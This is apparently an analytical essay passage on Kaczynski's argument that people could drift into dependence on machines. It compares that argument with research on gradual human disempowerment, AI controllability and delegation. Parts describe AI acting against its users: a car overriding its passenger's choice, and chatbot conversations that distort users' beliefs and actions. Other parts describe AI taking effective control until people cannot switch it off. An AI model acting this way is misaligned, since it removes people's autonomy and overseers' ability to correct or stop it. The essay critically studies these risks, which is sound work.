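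Butler, an English novelist then farming sheep in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in a local newspaper in 1863. He argued, at least half in jest, that machines were evolving much faster than animals, that people were creating their own successors, and that the machines would one day keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. He called for war to the death against every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun. That last remark is close to Kaczynski's point that people would be unable to switch the machines off. But Butler's humans only feed and tend the machines, whereas Kaczynski's also let the machines make decisions for them.

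In Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. They come to worship it, and nobody understands the whole of it any longer, so when it breaks down nobody can repair it and they die. As in Kaczynski's dependence case, people lose both their understanding of the machines and their ability to live without them, but Kaczynski's machines keep working.

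Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, comes closest to anticipating the passage. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he warned people against letting a machine decide how they should act unless they had first examined how it would decide, since it might follow its instructions to the letter with terrible results. He also feared that one group of people would use such machines to control everyone else, which is most of the elite case that Kaczynski's manifesto described 45 years later. The passage adds more on dependence. Wiener thought machines would do harm because people had given them the wrong purpose, so he advised choosing the purpose with great care. In Kaczynski's account, people could become dependent even if the machines have exactly the right purpose, and choosing it carefully would only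 make people readier to rely on them.

### Self-propagating systems

In 1995 Kaczynski explained the drift into dependence on machines as a series of small steps, each of which looks beneficial. In *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011), he offered a more general explanation based on natural selection, which he expanded in his book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016).

Kaczynski defines a self-propagating system as one that tends to promote its own survival and propagation, either by growing in size or power or by giving rise to new systems with some of its traits. Examples include organisms, wolf packs and beehives, as well as nations, companies, trade unions and political parties, whether or not any member intends the group to spread. He says that the systems best suited to survive and propagate will tend to do so better than the rest, and admits that this is a tautology. His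 substantive claims are the propositions he adds to it, which he says he cannot prove but finds intuitively plausible.

His most important claim is that, in the short term, selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for later consequences. He imagines several small kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more land can feed more people and raise a larger army, so it conquers any neighbour that spares its trees. Eventually reckless kingdoms rule the whole region, and they all collapse when the forest is gone, though prudence would have saved them.

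A second proposition, which bears directly on the dependence argument, is that systems living inside a larger system tend to become dependent on it, because those that spend resources preparing for its failure lose out to those that don't. Kaczynski's example is the vertebrates that moved onto land. Keeping their gills in case they had to return to the water would have been a useless burden, so they lost them. Whales, which descend from these vertebrates, now drown if they stay underwater too long.

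This gives the dependence argument something it lacked in 1995, a reason why sensible precautions might not last. An electricity company that pays people to stay in practice at running the grid by hand can still do without automation, but a rival that saves the wages can charge less. A regulator can remove the disadvantage by requiring every company in the country to do the same, but countries also compete, and a country without the requirement has cheaper power. Kaczynski doesn't consider how much cheaper, although this matters a great deal.

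He then predicts that the system will destroy itself. Fast transport and communication allow some groups to operate across the whole world, and selection concentrates power in a few of them. These groups compete without restraint, using the full force of modern technology. Because the world is now complex and tightly linked, a failure in one place spreads everywhere, as in a badly designed nuclear plant. He calls eventual global disaster "a near certainty" and expects at most some very simple organisms to survive.

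Kaczynski thinks that neither one victorious system nor an agreement among several would end the competition, because the world would still be complex and tightly linked, the victor's own parts would start fighting each other once they had no outside enemy, and new rivals would keep appearing. He also uses the theory to explain why astronomers have never detected radio signals from other civilisations, arguing that they all destroyed themselves. The silence lends his theory almost no support, because it fits equally well with there being no such civilisations.

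### Are states and companies enough like organisms?

Selection among organisms works because offspring are numerous and inherit their parents' traits. Companies seldom have offspring. They copy one another, merge, and change their practices over time. States rarely disappear, and many weak ones survive for centuries beside stronger neighbours. Kaczynski could reply that his definition includes systems that merely grow, and that copying may spread a ruthless practice faster than inheritance would. That is true, but companies and states can also copy restraint and, unlike animals, write it into law.

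The better objection comes from Kaczynski's own essay. He asks why the world could not be as well organised as the body of a mammal, in which millions of cells cooperate. He answers that mammals are the product of many millions of trials, whereas there will be only dozens or perhaps hundreds of contenders for world dominance. With so few, he says, selection is "highly inefficient" and cannot produce the subtle mechanisms that keep cells from fighting each other. That is reasonable, but if selection among global systems is too crude to produce cooperation, it may also be too crude to eliminate every system with a habit that puts it at a moderate disadvantage, such as foresight or care for pensioners. He could point instead to smaller companies, which exist in their millions and often fail, but governments can forbid those companies from adopting the habits he fears.

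The record on restraint is mixed. Kaczynski writes that nobody has limited the development of powerful but dangerous technologies, which overlooks the treaties on biological and chemical weapons that had encouraged Joy. He could have pointed out that the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons treaty on a huge scale. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is harder for him to explain. Under it, nearly every country gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though a country that cheated would have gained in the short term. Affordable substitutes made this easier. Short-sighted competition therefore looks like a strong tendency, but people can sometimes overcome it, especially when restraint requires little sacrifice, so it doesn't make Kaczynski's conclusion nearly certain.

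### When people stop being worth their keep

In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski applies the theory to human beings. Governments and companies now look after many people who are no use to them, such as the very old and prisoners serving life sentences. He thinks they do so only because they still need the majority, who feel compassion for these people and would resent a system that planned to discard them too. Once machines did everything the systems need, the majority would no longer be useful either. People would then have to give better value for their cost than any machine, and they are expensive because they need food, housing, schooling, entertainment and a lot of sleep. Selection would favour systems that got rid of them, perhaps in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion.

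In paragraph 174 of the 1995 passage, an elite decides the fate of everyone else, so its character matters. In the 2016 version its character doesn't matter, because the elite is superfluous too and meets the same fate as the masses. The machines also need fewer abilities. Paragraph 172 supposes that they do everything better than people, but in 2016 they only need to make better technical decisions about the short-term survival and growth of the systems they serve. They don't have to understand art, be tactful or hold a conversation, because there will be no people to talk to. The danger in 2016 is that the systems can do without people, rather than that people can't do without the machines.

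Kaczynski later required less of the machines, which makes his argument stronger. He also stopped making the outcome depend on the elite's character, which makes it bolder. In an invented example, two states run entirely by machines would each grow by 5 per cent a year if they reinvested all their output. One spends 1 per cent of its output on keeping its people alive and comfortable, so it grows by 4.95 per cent, while the other spends nothing on them. After a century the ruthless state is only about 5 per cent larger, hardly enough to guarantee a conquest. If the kind state spends 20 per cent instead, it grows by 4 per cent, and its rival ends up 2.6 times its size.

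The argument therefore depends on what share of output goes to supporting people, but Kaczynski considers only whether they cost more than machines. In a very rich economy the share could be tiny. Very fast growth would help his argument somewhat: at 50 per cent a year, even the 1 per cent share leaves the ruthless state about 40 per cent larger after a century. But someone would still have to show that the systems were otherwise so evenly matched that this margin decided the outcome.

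Kaczynski's evidence that the process has begun is weak. He cites press reports of cuts to pensions and other benefits in the United States and Europe, mostly from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments had more obvious reasons to save money. He concedes there will be "ups and downs".

The two forecasts are also in slight tension, because if the system soon destroys itself, it may never discard people. Kaczynski avoids a contradiction by offering the second forecast to those who reject the first, much as he did in the manifesto.

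### The attack on Kurzweil's immortality

Kaczynski aims this argument at Kurzweil and other "techies" who expect to live for centuries by preserving their bodies, merging with machines, or copying their minds into computers. He doubts that the copying will ever be accurate enough, but grants for the sake of argument that all three will become technically possible. He objects to the techies' assumption that whatever is possible and desirable will be done, pointing out that the world doesn't feed and house everyone even though it already could.

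Kurzweil proposed that humans merge with machines to avoid being outclassed by them. Kaczynski makes a good case in reply that a hybrid would keep its human part only as long as that part was useful. When an artificial component did the job more efficiently, hybrids that adopted it would outcompete the rest. Even a surviving biological part would lose love, compassion and the desire for freedom wherever these got in the way. Copied minds would face the same pressure. This reply depends on competition being as fierce and exact as Kaczynski says, but Kurzweil needs to explain what would relax it.

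Kaczynski is less convincing when he uses the extinction of species to predict what will happen to individual techies. He says that only a tiny percentage of the species that ever lived have living descendants, so any given techie's chance of survival is minute. But a species can last for millions of years, and most techies would be satisfied with that. Kaczynski anticipates this objection and replies that rapid change speeds up extinction, and that Kurzweil himself expects change to become explosive. This reply works against Kurzweil, but not against someone who hopes for a long life and slower change.

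Kaczynski ends by calling the techies' beliefs a religion, "Technianity", in which the Singularity (the moment when technical progress becomes explosive) corresponds to Judgement Day and the techies are the elect. The comparison may explain why some people find Kurzweil appealing, but it has no bearing on whether he is right. The charge is also odd coming from Kaczynski, who himself looked forward to a small, deeply committed group bringing about the collapse of industrial society.

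### Strong AI and the letters

Kaczynski's view of artificial intelligence was more moderate than his reputation suggests. In a note to the same chapter, he says he has "little doubt" that people could build devices with greater general intelligence than humans, given enough time and resources. He cites the first two paragraphs of his letter of 5 April 2005 to the philosopher David Skrbina, which suggests he had held this opinion for at least a decade. He was unsure such devices would arrive as soon as Kurzweil predicted. He also doubted that the world's leading organisations would ever need such intelligence, in which case they might never pay for it.

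That doubt now looks mistaken, since leading companies are competing to build general-purpose models. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis working with one of these models, Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Kaczynski's mistake barely weakens his argument, which he deliberately designed to hold without strong AI.

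This proof prompted people to share Kaczynski's letter about the end of human-centred mathematics. Sagar mentions the letter but gives no date, addressee or quotation. The date matters most. If Kaczynski wrote it in the 1990s, it was a striking forecast, but by the late 2010s, when computers had beaten the best human players at chess and Go, many people were saying similar things. Authorship matters too, because Kaczynski warned in his 2007 preface that someone had published an entirely spurious article under his name. Until someone matches the circulating text to a dated original, the letter is poor evidence of what he foresaw.

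## How the argument compares with current research on losing control gradually

AI researchers have occasionally quoted the passage but have seldom tested its argument. *Man and Machine* (2013), an essay on trust in AI, quotes two sentences of it in a footnote, taken from Joy, and ends the quotation just before the part where the machines take effective control. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes paragraph 173 in full, after reminding readers that Kaczynski killed people to bring the warning to public attention.

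Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He cites Kaczynski when discussing what could go wrong if researchers succeeded in giving such a machine human values. The citation fits there because Kaczynski's argument about dependence applies even if the machines behave well. Yampolskiy gives the example of a car that takes its passenger to the gym without being told to, because it has determined that exercise would do the passenger good. But he adds no argument of his own to Kaczynski's, and his proofs that full control is impossible don't rely on it.

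### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest recent case that people could lose control slowly. They begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do, a question Kaczynski never asks. They answer that it is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems have always needed people in order to function.

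Companies need workers, and the workers spend their wages on what companies make. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour and about 70 per cent is consumer spending. Governments need taxpayers, and they need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, so it tends to die out if it destroys them. If AI fills all these roles better or more cheaply, companies and governments can prosper without looking after people, and ideas can spread without human believers. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the economy looked rich.

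Kulveit and colleagues think that even a healthy state could spread the damage from a failing economy by trying to correct it. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the profits and pays everyone an income. People can eat, but they now depend on the state they used to fund, so the government has more power over them and less reason to listen to them. The companies that profit can spend money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the state steps in to protect people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and watch.

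The best evidence in this research comes from states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, as many countries adopting AI are now, and it has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, so it tests only part of the argument.

### How it differs from the passage

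In paragraph 173, Kaczynski describes people delegating decisions to machines because the machines get better results. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people delegate to keep up with competitors, since a company or country that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that doesn't. This argument is closer to Kaczynski's later theory of self-propagating systems than to the manifesto, and it helps explain why people who saw the danger might still delegate.

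In both accounts, the outcome can happen without anyone intending it and without the machines wanting power. Kulveit and colleagues do allow that some actors may deliberately push the process along, such as AI companies that resist regulation to protect their future profits.

Kaczynski presents dependence and rule by an elite as alternatives, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe how one could lead to the other. Today even a dictator needs people to police the streets and run the ministries, which limits how badly he can treat them. AI that did those jobs would remove that limit. This gives a reason, which paragraph 174 lacks, to think that people whose work nobody needs would also lose political power. But the rulers would then face the same pressure to let AI make decisions, and might lose control too.

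The two accounts also differ about why people couldn't go back. In Kaczynski's account, people can neither make the decisions themselves nor survive without the machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people may also lose any means of forcing a change, because a strike by people without jobs would achieve nothing and an automated police force could break up protests before they grew. They could lose those means even if switching off the machines were technically easy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a milder condition, in which an organisation keeps the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but has no workable alternative to it. Fallback systems, experienced staff and rehearsed procedures can make stopping less disruptive, so on this view whether people can go back depends partly on whether they choose to maintain these safeguards.

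The two differ most in their remedies. Kaczynski wants to bring down industrial society, while Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much influence people are losing, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also want to require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue and develop AI delegates that represent people's interests. Yet they are almost as doubtful about rules as Kaczynski is. They argue that the more value people give up by following a rule, the greater their incentive to get around it, and that a country that holds back on AI may fall behind. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, though they believe people can still intervene.

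They don't mention Kaczynski, Joy or Kurzweil in the text or the references. They credit other writers on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks. Similarity between arguments doesn't establish influence, as Fleming showed with Kaczynski's own supposed sources, and there is no other evidence of influence here.

### Krook on outsourced decisions

Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) is closer to the manifesto. He imagines an AI that is wiser than people and acts in their best interests. Ignoring its advice means choosing a worse outcome, so people let it decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them well, but with the whole human race as the ward.

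Kaczynski supposes that decisions become too complex for people. Krook adds that people would also get worse at deciding, because they would lose skills such as critical thinking through lack of use. If both are right, people could come to depend on machines even for decisions that their grandparents made easily.

Krook also assumes that nothing could adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. He defends this by citing slave owners in the American South, who claimed that their slaves were happy, and quoting Frederick Douglass's reply that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. The example doesn't settle the matter, because the slave owners' claim was false and the difficult case is a person whom the machines do make happy. Kaczynski admits that such people might exist but objects to their condition anyway. His position is more candid than Krook's, though he can't prove it either.

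### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that makes the problem worse but neglects feedback that might slow it, and that it treats people almost as onlookers. He cites the Luddites, as well as the English farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He expects some people to become loyal to the AI industry because they live off it, and others to organise against it. He also doubts that Europe, China and the United States would all lose control at the same speed, since their institutions differ.

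His most interesting idea is the "social singularity", a point at which people react so strongly to the expected arrival of very powerful AI that they change whether or how it arrives. A forecast like Kaczynski's could then help prevent the outcome it predicts.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss why people might fail to coordinate and what they could do about it. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. His examples mostly concern lost jobs, which people notice at once. In the drift that paragraph 173 describes, people get better decisions at every step, so they have less to protest against. Still, Jedlička's point is a strong objection to calling the outcome inevitable. Kaczynski himself must have believed that people could resist technology, since he called for a revolution.

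### Evidence on delegation and skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when AI helps them comes from Polish doctors looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, studied four centres that had introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

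That is a large drop in a short time, but Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign patients at random, and something else may have changed. The doctors also performed 734 colonoscopies with the AI, so they were probably busier than before. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, less often than they had without it before it was introduced. Lost skill alone can't easily explain this. No one tested whether a few weeks of practice would restore the old rate, which is the question that matters for Kaczynski's claim that people would be unable to return.

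*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, examined how people hand over personal judgement. The researchers, two of whom (Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud) had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, value judgements in one in 2,100 and actions in one in 6,000. An example of a distorted action is a person sending a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it and later regretting it.

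These rates are low, but there are so many conversations that they still represent many people. They reflect an AI's judgement of the potential for harm in conversations on one company's service. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others, which fits Kaczynski's picture of people giving up decisions willingly. But he supposes that they do so because the machines decide better. Some of these users seem to have handed over their judgement without getting a better result, so people may give up more decisions than his argument assumes, including ones that machines don't make better.

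AI companies are also quickly delegating their own work to AI. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September 2026 and speeds up the development of its successor. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it measures who wrote the code, which may differ from who decided what to build.

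Anthropic's engineers could presumably go back to writing code by hand. They would survive but fall behind their competitors, so for now they face the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe, not yet the dependence Kaczynski describes. The company could test how close they are to that dependence by switching Claude off for two weeks and seeing what stopped working. Neither the studies nor the company's figure comes close to such a test.

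### Drift or handover: the dispute of November 2026

Kaczynski said he was not suggesting that people would voluntarily turn power over to the machines. In November 2026, however, some people in the AI industry were debating whether humans should willingly step aside, as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Castro's (2026) summary of that report, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, some people inside Anthropic think sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

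Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he opposes handing government over to AI but thinks that letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases.

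This distinction would rule out a deliberate handover of government, but it might not prevent the drift Kaczynski describes, in which people hand over tasks, each for a good reason, until the tasks that remain matter little. A minister who asks an AI what the law is, which bill to propose and how to word it still governs in name. Castro remarks that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to separate the question of machines governing people from that of machines doing more of people's work. Amodei has a partial answer. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI and to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself, and limits of that kind apply to tasks, where the drift would happen.

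*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes people entrusting "more and more critical decisions" to AI as the economy grows more complex, until they lose the skills to take back command and depend on it too heavily to switch it off. AI gains effective control without a coup, through many small decisions that each save time or money. The wording is very close to paragraph 173 of the manifesto, but Kaczynski is not among the paper's 52 references, and the resemblance could easily be a coincidence. The paper proposes legal duties of loyalty for AI systems and better forecasts to help people see where their decisions lead.

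Kaczynski was right that people can lose control without deciding to give it up, and that leaders don't prevent a gradual loss of control just by rejecting a handover. He was wrong to treat a voluntary handover as too unlikely to discuss. The dispute also supports Jedlička, because people were arguing loudly about losing control while they still had it.

### From the forecast to the remedy

Moen argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski's forecast, even if correct, wouldn't justify destroying industrial society. He grants that nobody can reliably predict what a new technology will do, just as nobody could have known that the printing press would set off the Reformation. He also grants that technological progress is an arms race in which people who hold back lose ground.

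Moen's main objection is that Kaczynski judges the harms of technology and the harms of nature by different standards. In paragraph 69, Kaczynski says that primitive man could accept the risk of disease stoically because it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why stoicism can't also make the troubles of industrial life tolerable. Kaczynski also leaves out the benefits of technology, such as a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Leaving out these benefits and discounting natural harms makes it seem that people have nothing to lose by fighting the system.

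Moen adds that Kaczynski predicts every technological future will be bad, even though he denies that any society can predict its own behaviour for long. Kaczynski's remedy of giving up industry also fails by his own reasoning, because unless every country gave it up together, those that kept it would gain an advantage over the rest. Moen prefers stronger institutions, more international cooperation and research on catastrophic risks.

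Kaczynski would reply most strongly if he dropped the double standard and argued from timing. In paragraph 3 of the manifesto, he argues that the bigger the system grows, the more disastrous its breakdown will be, so it had better break down soon. The dependence argument gives this some force, because if switching off the machines will one day amount to suicide, people who wait for proof may wait too long. He could add that Moen's institutions would have to steer a process that Moen agrees nobody can predict, and that even Kulveit and colleagues have no plausible plan.

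The reply is serious, but it depends on numbers that Kaczynski never gives. Let *p* be the chance that people permanently lose control if industrial society continues, and *q* the chance that a collapse would prevent that loss for good. Let *L* be how bad the loss would be, and *C* the harm done by the collapse. Collapse is better than carrying on only if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*.

*C* is enormous, since roughly half the world's people eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser. *q* is probably small, because some countries might keep their machines and because, as Kaczynski admits in paragraph 212, industrial society might eventually develop again. If *p* were one half and *q* one tenth (figures invented for illustration), losing control would have to be more than 20 times as bad as a collapse that killed billions.

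Someone who cares about every future generation might accept even that. But they would have to compare collapse with the other ways to lower *p*, such as paying people to keep up their skills and limiting AI's part in building its successors, neither of which would cause starvation. Kaczynski would answer that such restraints never last. His case for collapse therefore depends on that claim, but the Montreal Protocol has so far lasted nearly forty years.
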